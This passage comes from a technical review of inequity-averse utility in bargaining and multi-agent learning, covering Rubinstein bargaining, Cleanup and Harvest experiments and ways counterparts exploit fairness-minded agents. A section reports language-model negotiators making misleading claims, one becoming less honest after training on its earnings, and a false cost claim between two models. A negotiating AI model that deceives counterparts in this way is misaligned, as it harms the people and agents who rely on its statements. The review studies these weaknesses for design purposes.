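When the parties are selfish, the proposer keeps 66.7 percent and the partner gets 33.3 percent. The partner's share falls to 28.6 percent at α = 1 and β = 0.25, and to 25.7 percent at α = 1 and β = 0.6. A β of 0.6 is too low to produce equality here because the threshold for strong guilt is two thirds, as in a market with two competing responders. In Montero's example with five parties, where three must agree, the proposer keeps 60 percent when the parties are selfish and about 70 percent when α = 0.75 and β = 0.5.

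Envy weakens the partner's bargaining position because a refusal no longer leaves everyone equal. The partner may be left out of the next deal and get nothing while the other two share the whole sum. The more envious the partner is, the worse that outcome is for it, so it will accept a smaller share now. Guilt also lowers the value of refusing, because it makes becoming the proposer and taking a large share less attractive.

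If all three parties had to agree, the same calculation would give each of them a third, whatever their weights. A designer who sets the rules of a multi-agent negotiation can therefore prevent the problem by requiring unanimity, although any agent could then block a deal.

The result also changes when delay destroys more of the value. At δ = 0.5, the partner's share is 16.7 percent when all parties are selfish and 27.5 percent with α = 1 and β = 0.25. The partner's refusal now destroys half of the value and leaves everybody with nothing until the next vote. At δ = 0.9, the same weights lower the partner's share from 30 to 28.3 percent. A higher δ brings two equally patient parties closer to an equal split, but in a majority vote it can make the fairness term reduce the partner's share instead of raising it.

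Experiments with people have not shown the perverse effect. Montero cites work by Guillaume Fréchette and colleagues in which participants rejected very small offers and divided the money more equally than selfish theory predicts. *Why should majority voting be unfair?* (2017) also reports equitable outcomes, but classifies only around 10 percent of participants as inequity averse. Most fitted a form of altruism that depends on a reference point. These results are a reason to doubt Montero's prediction for people, but give little reason to doubt it for artificial agents, because a designer can build them to maximise exactly the utility that the prediction assumes.

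### Delay when envy or patience is private

All the agreements so far are immediate because each party knows the other's weights and patience, and can work out which offer the other will accept. When this information is private, a party may refuse an offer to show the other its weights or patience.

In *Incomplete Information about Social Preferences Explains Equal Division and Delay in Bargaining*, Kohler (2012) analysed a three-round game between a selfish seller and a buyer. The seller proposes in rounds one and three, and the buyer in round two. The buyer is either selfish or so envious that it refuses anything below half, and only the buyer knows which.

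If at least half of all buyers are envious, even this selfish seller immediately offers an equal split to avoid the risk of refusal, and both types of buyer accept.

If selfish buyers are common enough, the seller opens with a demand that only they accept. With δ = 0.6 and 60 percent selfish buyers, it demands 76 percent. A selfish buyer accepts the remaining 24 percent, but an envious buyer refuses and offers the seller nothing in round two. The seller rejects this offer but learns from it that the buyer is envious, so it offers half in round three.

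The absurd offer is convincing because a selfish buyer would not make it. In round two, a selfish buyer can keep 40 percent immediately by giving the seller 60 percent, while waiting another round for half would be worth only 30 percent.

By round three the sum has lost 64 percent of its original value, so each side gets 18 percent of the original. The gamble raises the seller's average payoff from 50 to 52.8 percent of the original sum, while delay destroys 25.6 percent of it on average.

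In this example, a credible way to reveal the buyer's envy would help both sides. The seller would offer an envious buyer half straight away, and a selfish buyer would still get 24 percent. But just stating envy would not be credible, since every selfish buyer would do the same. An AI agent might do better if the counterpart could inspect its weights, provided the agent acts on them.

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch studied a game in which each party's discount rate, rather than the fairness weights, was private information. One party was selfish, and the other's utility was its own share minus γ times the square of that share's distance from one half. A party may hold out to show that it is patient and should get a better deal. Mauleon and Vannetelbosch calculated the longest delay that can occur in equilibrium, which they regard as a good proxy for the average delay.

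A stronger fairness concern shortened the maximum delay. When both discount rates could be anywhere from 4 to 32 percent a year, the maximum was 50 days at γ = 0.1 and 32 days at γ = 1. With a narrower range of 10 to 26 percent, it fell from 9 days to 6. The fairness concern moves the possible agreements closer to an equal split, so the selfish party has less to gain by waiting. The party that cares about fairness also concedes sooner, because it loses less utility by accepting a smaller but more equal share.

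Mauleon and Vannetelbosch expect delays to shrink further if both parties have Fehr-Schmidt utilities, but they did not prove it. Their result does not contradict Kohler's, because the two models differ in what information is private. A known preference for equality narrows the range of outcomes worth fighting over, whereas hidden envy gives a selfish proposer a reason to gamble and an envious responder a reason to refuse.

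Private information can also prevent a deal. In a double auction, a buyer and a seller each name a price, and they trade only if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Kohler and Schlag report that *Bargaining and inequity aversion* (Rasch, Wambach and Wiener, 2012) found that trade can break down as envy becomes very strong, while more guilt may make the auction more efficient. The breakdown makes sense if neither side knows how much the other gains from the trade, because almost any price might then leave a party with a smaller gain than the other's. If that party's α is large enough, even a small risk of this outweighs the profit. Setting α very high to discourage low offers is therefore dangerous for an agent that cannot observe its counterpart's gains.

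### Different ideas of a fair division

The Fehr-Schmidt formula treats an equal split as fair. But if one party supplied 70 percent of the money or computing time for a joint project, both may think a 70/30 split is fairer. *Asymmetric Fair Divisions in Rubinstein Bargaining* (Mutluer, 2017) replaces the equal split with any division both parties agree is fair. On the original formula's scale, the fairness penalty is then 2α for each unit a party receives below its fair share and 2β for each unit above it.

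Very patient parties with weak guilt reach exactly the division they consider fair, as long as it is not too unequal. At α = 1 and β = 0.25, this holds for any fair share between 14.3 and 85.7 percent, so a 70/30 standard produces a 70/30 deal. Outside that range, the result lies between the fair division and an equal split. A party with a fair share of 95 percent gets about 84 percent, slightly less than it would get with a fair share of 85 percent. A designer can give two agents a standard based on contributions without losing the stability of the equal split, but both agents must use the same standard.

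When they do not, there may be no possible deal. As Mutluer and Kohler and Schlag report, Sigbjørn Birkeland and Bertil Tungodden showed in 2014 that incompatible views of fairness can leave two parties with no division that both prefer to disagreement. Mutluer's version of the formula shows how this happens. A party that considers c its fair share, and gets nothing without a deal, will refuse any share below

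2αc / (1 + 2α)

If both parties have α = 1 and each thinks it deserves 70 percent, each accepts any share of at least 46.7 percent, so they can still agree on an equal split. Once each thinks it deserves more than 75 percent, their acceptance thresholds add up to more than the whole sum. At α = 4 the limit falls to 56.25 percent, so two agents this envious fail to agree even if each thinks it deserves only 57 percent. Patience and full knowledge of each other's weights do not help, because no offer is acceptable to both. A high α therefore leaves little room for agreement when the parties' fairness standards differ, although it protects an agent from exploitation when both accept the same standard.

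Defining the fair division by bargaining power also has a problem. *Alternating-Offers Bargaining with Nash Bargaining Fairness Concerns* (2023) uses the division that Nash's bargaining solution would give, which depends partly on how much each party cares about fairness. If two parties have equal bargaining power but fairness weights of 1 and 0, the fair share for the party with weight 1 is two thirds. An owner could therefore enlarge its agent's "fair" share by making the agent more sensitive to falling short of it.

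## The fairness term as a reward in reinforcement learning

The calculations so far assume that each agent knows its best move. A reinforcement-learning agent has to find that move by trial and error, repeating actions that earned it reward. If a designer subtracts the Fehr-Schmidt penalties from the reward, the agent learns to maximise its subjective utility instead of its material payoff. But Fehr and Schmidt wrote their formula for a single set of final payoffs, while a learning agent receives its rewards one step at a time, often at different times from the other agents.

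### From one payoff to a stream of rewards

Comparing rewards step by step would misjudge even a fair arrangement. Two agents that take turns to collect an apple end up equal, but at every step one of them is ahead by a whole apple. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compared running totals instead. Each agent j has a total that fades over time and grows with each new reward:

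eⱼ(t) = γλ · eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t)

Here rⱼ(t) is the agent's material reward at step t. The learner's discount factor per step, γ, corresponds to δ in bargaining, and λ is a second number that makes old rewards fade faster. The subjective reward then applies the Fehr-Schmidt penalties to the totals of N agents:

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

To compute this penalty, each agent has to see every other agent's total at every step. Because older rewards count for less, an agent can also change its penalty by changing when it collects a reward.

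The penalty applies again at every step while a gap lasts, so α and β have different meanings than in a one-off game. Suppose γλ is 0.9 and an agent that is already ahead of everyone picks one more apple, worth 1. The apple raises its lead by 1 at this step, 0.9 at the next, 0.81 at the one after, and so on, for a total of 10. Ignoring the discounting of later penalties, β = 0.05 gives an extra guilt penalty of 0.5, half the value of the apple. If β is above 0.1, or 1 − γλ in general, the penalty exceeds the apple's value and the agent does better not to pick it.

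Fehr and Schmidt's limit of β below 1 is therefore too loose for running totals, and a designer has to calculate the right limit from how fast the totals fade. The boundary between weak and strong guilt also falls, from 0.5 to 0.05 when two parties divide a fixed sum and γλ is 0.9.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two simple video games with A3C, a standard learning method. Each agent learned separately and saw only the part of the map around it and the running totals. In both games, an apple gave a reward of 1, and an agent could give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

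In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, which lies elsewhere. Cleaning earns no reward, so each agent does better by staying in the field while others clean. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the apples run out.

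Learners without a fairness term did badly in both games. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of weights and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleared large amounts of waste, and the group collected many more apples. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, since this produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

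In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement. Envy brought a much larger one, and a single envious agent among the five was enough to produce it. That agent fined others as they picked too many apples, and they learned to hold back. This protected the apples, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines.

Hughes and colleagues then delayed the penalties, and the benefit disappeared in both games. Part of the term's benefit here therefore has little to do with fairness. Overpicking brings immediate reward but does its damage much later, and a learner has trouble connecting the two. A prompt penalty serves as an early warning, which an agent that could foresee the damage would need less.

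The guilt penalty also depends on how many others in the group cooperate. Suppose that a share p of a large group cooperates, and that cooperators each earn c while free riders each earn a larger amount d. A free rider's average lead over the others is p(d − c), so its guilt penalty is βp(d − c), where β now stands for the full penalty per unit of a lasting lead. A free rider still comes out ahead as long as βp is below 1. When few others cooperate, even an agent with a guilt penalty does better by free riding.

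Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required guilt throughout the group. They named two other limits: the agents react to past rewards, not predicted ones, and the designer has to choose the right mix of agents, which is harder when the players' positions differ. They left open whether evolution would produce such inequity-aversion weights.

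### Later tests of the same agent

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) used inequity-averse agents as a baseline for their own method. The agents using their method valued the other agent's reward as well as equality, and looked at future rewards instead of past ones. The games had two players, and in Cleanup half of all attempts to clean failed.

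| Agents | Cleanup: group reward per step | Cleanup: runs in which both agents cleaned | Harvest: group reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0 of 10 | 0.49 |
| Rewarded for the group's average | 0.18 | 0 of 10 | 0.58 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.14 | 2 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Altruism plus fairness | 0.31 | 9 of 10 | 0.72 |

The inequity-averse pairs barely beat the selfish ones in Cleanup and did worse in Harvest, although the Harvest figures come from a single random seed. In Cleanup they divided the apples more equally than the selfish pairs, scoring 0.60 against 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. The split was more equal mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because the pair cleaned more.

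In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) retested the agent of Hughes and colleagues with a newer learning method and eight new random seeds. In Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made the agents stop eating, as expected from the arithmetic above when β is too large, so Mohamed and colleagues had to use a weak one. In Harvest, with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged −1,935. The agents had almost stopped picking apples or were firing at one another. That loss equals about 38 successful fines with no apples eaten.

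This is much worse than the result in 2018, when envy improved the Harvest outcome despite the fines. The learning method, the group size and the choice of weights all differed, so it is hard to say which caused the change. But a designer can't count on the 2018 result carrying over to a new setting. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) also saw inequity-averse agents stop moving in Harvest when each apple was worth three times as much to half of the group.

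Mohamed and colleagues attributed the problem in Cleanup to comparing agents by their past rewards. The running totals put an agent that has just eaten many apples ahead of one that is clearing waste, even though the second will soon have apples to pick. In their version, each agent used its own model to estimate the others' rewards and added an estimate of what they would earn later. With five agents, each then ate about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning, and the poorest agent earned more than twice as much as under the original method.

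The group's total was about 12 percent below the 1,530 apples that agents produced under simple benevolence, which rewards an agent when the others do well. But the poorest of the benevolent agents got nothing, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning. In this game the fairness term made the division far more equal, with a modest loss of output. This advantage disappeared when agents could see only the area around them, because the estimates of future earnings then indicated gaps between agents that did not exist, and cooperation collapsed.

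Cleanup and Harvest are shared-resource problems rather than bargaining problems. Agents can't make or refuse offers, and the amount available depends on how they behave. A fairness term can raise every agent's reward in Cleanup by getting agents to clean the water, but in a price negotiation it can only shift money between the parties or stop a deal.

### A negotiator trained to split the gains

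Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, trained an agent called FDHC to sell a used car. The seller could not go below $12,500 and the buyer could not go above $13,500, so they had $1,000 to divide, and a price of $13,000 split it equally. The language model GPT-3.5 generated candidate offers. A second network, trained on the system's negotiations with itself, estimated which offer would lead to the best reward.

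The reward was not the Fehr-Schmidt utility. It was the smaller of the two parties' gains, counted as positive if the agent got at least half and as negative if it got less. Shea and Yu wanted the agent to aim for an equal split and to prefer errors in its own favour. Leaving aside a small allowance for the value of walking away, the published formula gives these rewards:

| Agent's share of the gains | Reward |
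|---|---|
| 60% | 40 |
| 50% | 50 |
| 49% | −49 |
| 40% | −40 |
| 10% | −10 |
| No deal | 0 |

The equal split scores highest, as intended, but below one half, smaller shares score higher than larger ones. An agent that can't get half scores better by giving nearly everything away than by accepting 49 percent, and better still by reaching no deal. The Fehr-Schmidt utility avoids this fault because below one half it always rises with the agent's own share.

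The agent still produced much fairer prices than the other models did. When it sold to a buyer run by GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, the gap between the two sides' gains averaged 12 percent of the total over 100 simulated negotiations, or about a 56/44 split. With GPT-4 as the seller, the gap was 57 percent. With human buyers, in 30 conversations per seller, the gap was 30 percent for the agent and 61 percent for GPT-4.

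These results do not isolate the effect of the fairness reward, since no comparison removed only the fairness target. They also can't show how often negotiations with people fail, because Shea and Yu discarded conversations in which the human walked away from a profitable deal.

Shea and Yu acknowledged that a counterpart might find a strategy that exploits the agent, and one is easy to construct from their rules. On its last turn, the agent offers to sell for $100 more than its minimum, or accepts the buyer's offer if that is higher. This makes a deal almost certain, but a buyer who knows the rule and the number of turns can wait for that offer and keep $900 of the $1,000.

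Other developers train negotiators without a fairness term. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models that receive one reward at the end of each negotiation. In price bargaining, that reward measures how much of the available range the model captured. It does not penalize taking more than half, but the model may still learn to stop there if its counterpart refuses bad offers.

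### Fair offers without a fairness term

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, found that purely selfish learners can arrive at equal splits. Two agents played the ultimatum game millions of times, taking turns as proposer. A proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 percent, and a responder could set its acceptance threshold at any of these levels.

Both agents used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run reward expected from each action and updates it after every round. They chose their actions based on the previous round's offer and threshold, except for 1 percent of the time, when they chose at random.

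When the agents changed their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a weight of 0.9 per round, they made and demanded equal offers in about four out of five rounds. In most of the remaining rounds, the responder accepted a 30 percent offer. Agents that gave future rewards little weight settled on the low offer. Agents that updated their estimates too quickly also failed to reach a stable fair split.

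Patience matters because refusing a low offer can lead to better offers later. Suppose a responder refuses 30 percent, and the proposer then offers 50 percent in every later round. The responder gives up 30 points now and gains 20 per round afterwards. Those gains are worth 20γ/(1 − γ) today, so refusing increases the responder's total discounted reward if γ is above 0.6. In general, γ has to exceed the low offer divided by the equal share.

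This calculation ignores random moves and assumes that one refusal is enough, but it fits the simulations well. With a low offer of 30 percent and γ = 0.6, Zheng and colleagues found settings in which fair and low splits were equally common. With a low offer of 45 percent, the calculation puts the boundary at γ = 0.9, where the two splits were again about equally common. With a low offer of 10 percent, almost all offers were equal splits.

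Early in training, some responders raised their threshold and the proposer offered more. Others raised theirs, got another low offer and went back to accepting low offers. Once a pair had settled into either pattern, it rarely changed, so the share of fair offers depends a good deal on how many pairs reached the fair pattern early.

The three-option menu also favours an even split. A proposer that offers more than 30 percent must offer at least half, so the experiment can't produce a lasting 60/40 split. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged the small set of choices as a limitation. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from a second design, in which agents raise or lower their offers and thresholds. It also cautions that other models of learning might reproduce the same behaviour.

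Rubinstein showed that two patient, selfish parties divide a sum almost equally, so it should not be surprising that selfish learners reach equal splits. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that a negotiation result means almost nothing without the bargaining protocol and the discount factor. To credit a fairness term with an equal split, an experimenter has to train selfish agents under the same rules and show that their splits are less equal.

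### Adding a fairness reward to the same learners

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for the ultimatum game in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*. Their learners kept one table for material payoffs and another for fairness, and chose actions by a weighted average of the two. The fairness table recorded a bonus whenever both sides ended with the same amount. This is equivalent to a fixed penalty for any inequality, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt penalty grows with the gap.

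With fixed roles and no fairness reward, about 85 percent of offers and thresholds were equal splits. As the weight on fairness rose, the share of equal offers approached 100 percent. So when both agents can learn from each other's past choices and care about the future, most offers are fair without the explicit term, and adding it removes the remaining low offers.

The responders reacted less predictably. At a moderate weight, most of them lowered their threshold to 30 percent. The proposers' own fairness reward already kept their offers at half, so a high threshold gained the responders nothing and lost them a deal whenever a proposer made a low offer by accident. The lower threshold is sensible among fair partners, but a responder whose training stopped at that point would also accept 30 percent from a selfish proposer. At a higher weight, most responders went back to demanding half.

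When the reward depended only on fairness, responders used each of the three thresholds about equally often. A responder with the 80 percent threshold refuses an equal offer, which leaves both sides with nothing and earns the same fairness bonus as accepting the offer would. About a third of the bargains would fail in this way. The Fehr-Schmidt utility avoids this if it includes the agent's own payoff, because an equal split is then worth half the sum and a failed deal is worth zero.

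A fixed bonus has another drawback outside a three-option game. A 51/49 split earns no more of the bonus than a 90/10 split, so a learner that can name any price gets no signal as it approaches equality. The Fehr-Schmidt penalty provides this signal because it shrinks with each step toward an equal split.

The explicit fairness term made a much larger difference when Zhang and colleagues changed what the proposer could see. In this version, the proposer was rewarded only for money and saw only its own last offer, not the responder's threshold. When neither agent had a fairness reward, equal offers disappeared and the agents settled on offers of 30 percent. Giving the fairness reward to the responder alone brought equal offers back, and when its weight was large enough, nearly all offers were equal.

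A selfish responder refuses a low offer only if it expects the refusal to improve later offers. If the proposer doesn't respond in a way the responder can learn from, refusing stops being worthwhile. A responder with a strong enough fairness reward gains in the same round that it refuses. With a bonus of 0.2 for equality, it prefers no deal to a 30 percent share once the weight on fairness is above 0.6. It then keeps refusing whether or not earlier refusals raised later offers, and the proposer learns that low offers earn nothing. A Fehr-Schmidt responder also keeps refusing 30 percent offers if its α is above 0.75.

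The same reasoning applies to a counterpart that the agent will meet only once. In that case, a selfish responder has no reason to refuse, however patient it is, but an envious responder still does.

A dictator game is a cleaner test of what the fairness term adds, because the other side can't refuse and so the risk of refusal can't explain fair behaviour. Hughes and colleagues built one in which two agents were in separate rooms and only one room had apples. The agent with the apples could press a button that sent all its uneaten apples to the other room. Pressing it could only reduce that agent's material payoff, so ordinary learners had no reason to do so. Agents with a guilt term in their reward pressed it significantly more often.

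## Which payoffs the term compares, and how they can be misreported

A Fehr-Schmidt agent reacts to the payoffs it measures, which may not be the payoffs the parties receive. In most bargains, an agent knows its own gain but must estimate the other side's or trust what the other side reports. A counterpart that appears to gain less than it does lowers the agent's envy or raises its guilt, and so gets a better deal.

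### The size of the sum

The smallest offer a responder accepts is a fraction α/(1 + 2α) of the sum, so misreporting the sum changes that minimum. If a proposer with 100 to divide declares only 60, a responder with α = 1 accepts 20, when it would have required 33 of the true sum. Each hidden unit lowers the minimum by a third of a unit at α = 1 and by 0.44 at α = 4, so the most envious responders lose the most.

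People readily misstate the amount to be divided when they can. In *The Value of Lies in an Ultimatum Game with Imperfect Information* (Besancenot, Dubart and Vranceanu, 2013), proposers sent an unverifiable message about how much they had. Of these proposers, 88.5 percent understated the amount, by 20.5 percent on average, and offers were 19 cents lower for each euro hidden. The responders' decisions did not depend on the message, so the lies led to a net loss. A Fehr-Schmidt responder that believed the message would have been easier to cheat.

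A proposer can also mislead without saying anything. Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, had students divide $10. The average offer was $4.50 when the responder knew the sum and $3.57 when only the proposer knew it. *Asymmetric Information in Simple Bargaining Games* likewise found that informed proposers chose offers that did not reveal the true sum, and did so more when the responder could refuse.

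Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, varied what buyers and sellers knew. The buyer valued a good at 70 or 90, the seller could produce it for 10 or 30, and the buyer made a single offer. The 374 participants each played 30 rounds. The table gives results for the last ten rounds. Inequality is the buyer's payoff minus the seller's, as a percentage of the available gains.

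| Who knew both the value and the cost | Inequality | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 10.2 | 11.8% |
| Only the seller | 20.1 | 11.1% |
| Only the buyer | 20.6 | 10.6% |
| Neither side | 25.0 | 13.9% |

When the seller could not tell them apart, buyers with a value of 90 made offers much like those of buyers with a value of 70. If the buyer knew the seller's cost, hiding the value lowered a high-value buyer's offer by 6.8 units. For α = 1, the threshold formula gives almost the same drop, a third of the 20 units hidden. The match may be a coincidence, because Huang and colleagues found that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted the differences between the four conditions poorly. Sellers who did not know the buyer's value were 7.2 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer did not know their cost either, which suggests that they cared about what the buyer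 had intended.

An agent can protect itself from arbitrary lies by ignoring the declared sum and using its own estimate. Because the penalty is linear, only the expected sum matters as long as the offer is below half of every possible sum. Take a seller with a cost of 10 and α = 1 that considers the two buyer values equally likely. The gains are 60 or 80, so it demands a third of the expected 70, or 23.3. A high-value buyer therefore concedes less than the 26.7 it would under full information, while a low-value buyer is overcharged even if it reports honestly, because it would concede only 20 under full information.

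Another fix is for the proposer to offer a percentage of whatever the sum turns out to be, as in a royalty contract. The proposer then gains nothing by understating the sum, as long as somebody can check it when payment is due. In Croson's experiment, offers to uninformed responders averaged 35 cents more when proposers stated them as percentages instead of dollars, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak.

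### Misleading claims by language models

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had language models trade cheap goods such as rice and soap. Each side had a price limit, and the experimenters varied who knew the other side's limit. A judge model rated the informed side's honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true claims.

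Misleading the other side brought no advantage. In all five models tested, the uninformed side took between 58 and 70 percent of the gains. It usually relied on its prior estimate and opened with a price beyond the other side's real limit, while the informed side made a less demanding opening offer and conceded more. This gives some support for an agent that sticks to its own estimate.

When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on its own earnings, it got better prices, but its honesty score fell by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, even though nothing in the reward favoured deception. In one version, the trained seller's average price exceeded the most that the good was worth to the buyer. *PieArena* (2026) reports that in 3,270 negotiations between language models, a side that told one more lie per message than its counterpart took about 3.2 percentage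 points more of the sum. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the gain. Still, a designer should expect a counterpart trained for earnings to understate its earnings to a fairness-minded agent.

### Hidden income

Guilt creates a different vulnerability, because it can lead an agent to give money away unprompted. Suppose an agent with strong guilt holds 50, and its counterpart also holds 50 but reports only 30. The agent hands over 10 so that both appear to have 40. The agent now has 40, while the counterpart actually has 60.

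In general, the counterpart gains half of whatever it hides. The agent's own records contain no sign of a problem, because its measured utility is 40 with no penalty. If its utility were computed from the true payoffs at α = 1, it would be 20.

Audits deter a counterpart from hiding income only if the fine is large. Suppose an audit finds hidden income with probability q, and a counterpart that is caught returns the transfer and pays a fine. Hiding an amount h stops being profitable when the fine exceeds (1 − q)/q times h/2. With h = 20 and q = 0.1, the fine must exceed 90, which is nine times the possible gain of 10.

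People respond only partly to the risk that a lie will be found out. In *Who cares when value misreporting may be found out*, Di Cagno, Güth and colleagues had sellers send messages about a company's value to buyers who sometimes learned the truth. Two thirds of sellers exaggerated. When buyers were more likely to learn the truth, sellers told smaller lies, but truthful messages became only slightly more common.

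A simpler defence is to compare only the gains from the current deal. The counterpart can still hide side payments connected with the deal, but it cannot win a transfer by hiding its other wealth.

### The number of parties

The n-party formula averages the gaps over all other parties, and online a counterpart can often easily pose as several parties. An agent with α = 1 and β = 0.25 refuses a split that gives it 30 and its counterpart 70, because its utility would be 30 − 40 = −10. If the counterpart poses as four parties with 17.5 each, the agent seems to be ahead of all of them. It accepts the same 30, because its utility is now 30 − 0.25 × 12.5, or about 27.

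Two identities are already enough, since the agent then compares its 30 with two payoffs of 35 and has a utility of 25. If the counterpart divides its share equally among k identities, and a refusal leaves everyone with nothing, the agent's acceptance threshold is

α / [k(1 + α) + α]

| Identities used by the counterpart | Threshold at α = 1 | Threshold at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 44.4% |
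| 2 | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 7.4% |

Increasing the envy parameter α gives the agent little protection, because the threshold always stays below 1/(k + 1), the equal share among the parties that the agent believes are present. Empty accounts also lower the threshold. For the agent with α = 1 and β = 0.25, adding nine parties that receive nothing lowers it from 33 to 10 percent.

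Splitting into several identities can also leave a counterpart worse off. Suppose the agent alone decides how to divide 100. With β = 0.9, it gives a single recipient 50 but gives four recipients 20 each, so a counterpart posing as all four collects 80. With β = 0.6, it also gives a single recipient 50, but it gives four recipients nothing, because the β above which it shares equally rises from one half to four fifths. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a similar reversal in a voting game, where a player gains a third by splitting into two identities but loses by splitting into five.

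The obvious fix is to merge accounts that belong to the same owner, but the agent has to detect them. If it fails to notice that one owner has split a payoff across several accounts, it accepts too little. If it wrongly merges two independent parties that get 35 each, it sees one rival with 70 and refuses a deal that gives it 30, although its utility from the true payoffs would be 25.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) measures this trade-off in a different setting, payments to data suppliers. In one test, a cheater received 1.84 times the honest payoff with a poorly tuned detector, compared with 1.60 times under a standard payment rule with no detector. The poorly tuned detector had merged honest suppliers into large clusters, which increased the share going to the false identities in those clusters.

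*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) instead proposes shrinking the total payout as more participants appear, enough that creating extra identities is no longer profitable. In bargaining, this would also penalise groups that really are large.

### Timing

Demir and colleagues multiplied each learner's running total of reward by a discount factor of 0.99 and a decay of 0.9 at every step, so a payoff lost half its weight in six steps and 90 percent in 20. Their Harvest episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

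With these values, a counterpart that collects 100 and then waits 20 steps appears to have about 10. If the agent has just earned 40, the term counts it as 30 ahead when it is 60 behind. The comparison also omits payments that arrive after the episode ends.

The agent can also learn to exploit the same gap. The repeated guilt penalties for an apple normally add up to about nine times β, but an apple picked on the last step of the episode is penalized only once. With the β of 0.05 that Demir and colleagues used in Harvest, the total penalty falls from 0.46 to 0.05 of an apple, so the agent can reduce its guilt penalty by picking more of its apples at the end.

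A designer could remove the decay and, at each step, subtract from the agent's reward only the change in the penalty since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the penalty on the final gap, regardless of when the payoffs arrived. The designer would still have to keep recording payoffs until the last one arrives.

The designer must also decide whether to judge each deal separately or add up the payoffs over the whole relationship. Suppose two parties agree to take turns getting 70 and 30. An agent with α = 1 that judges each deal alone refuses the 30 when its turn comes, although the arrangement is equal overall. If the agent accepts the 30 because it counts the promised 70 in advance, the counterpart can take its own 70 and leave.

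A running account for the relationship can make a responder more lenient but never stricter. If the agent is already behind, the old gap remains whether it accepts or refuses, so the gap doesn't affect its decision. At α = 1, the agent still accepts as little as a third, however badly it did before. If the agent is ahead, refusing preserves a lead that the β term penalizes, so the agent accepts less. With β = 0.25 and a lead of 20, its threshold for the next 100 falls from 33 to 25. A counterpart can get the same concession from an agent that is actually level with it by hiding 20 of its earlier profit.

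### Units, costs and outside options

The Fehr-Schmidt term subtracts one payoff from another, so both must be in the same unit. If a counterpart reports its payoff in points worth two dollars each, and the agent treats a point as one dollar, the agent underestimates how far behind it is. At α = 1, its acceptance threshold falls from 33 to 20 percent, the same as with two false identities. Rescaling one side's utility changes the Fehr-Schmidt comparison but not the division chosen by Nash's bargaining solution.

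Even when people know the exchange rates, they disagree about which unit should be split equally. Kim, Moser and Kagel (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had people bargain over chips that were worth more to one side. Proposers generally followed whichever idea of fairness favored them. Responders refused unequal money splits more often when the proposer had clearly intended them.

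The wording of an offer can also matter. In Croson's experiment, responders who knew the sum being divided reported higher minimum demands when offers were stated as percentages than when the same offers were stated in dollars. An agent that converts every offer to money before comparing payoffs avoids this inconsistency.

Costs also affect which payoffs the term should compare, since an equal split of revenue is unequal after expenses if one side paid more of them. Comparing net payoffs solves this but rewards exaggerated costs. If two parties divide revenue of 100 and the counterpart falsely claims to have spent 20, an agent that equalises net payoffs gives it 60. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) documents a false cost claim in a negotiation between two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. Checking claimed costs against receipts or market prices would limit such claims.

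A false outside option works similarly. If the agent believes that the counterpart can get 20 elsewhere, it expects refusal to leave it 20 behind instead of equal. At α = 1, this lowers its acceptance threshold from 33.3 to 26.7.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

Measuring payoffs accurately does not help if equal payoffs are the wrong target. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years for an earlier conviction whatever happens. If that prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three, so a comparison of raw payoffs treats the betrayer as the victim.

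The tests used Harvest, with ten agents, and Coins, in which each of two agents can collect coins of its own colour or take the other's, which causes the other agent a loss. In one version of each game, items were worth 0.5 to some agents and 1.5 to others. Ordinary inequity-averse agents with the lower reward fell behind even when everyone cooperated. In Harvest, these agents stopped moving, and the agents with the higher reward collected the remaining apples.

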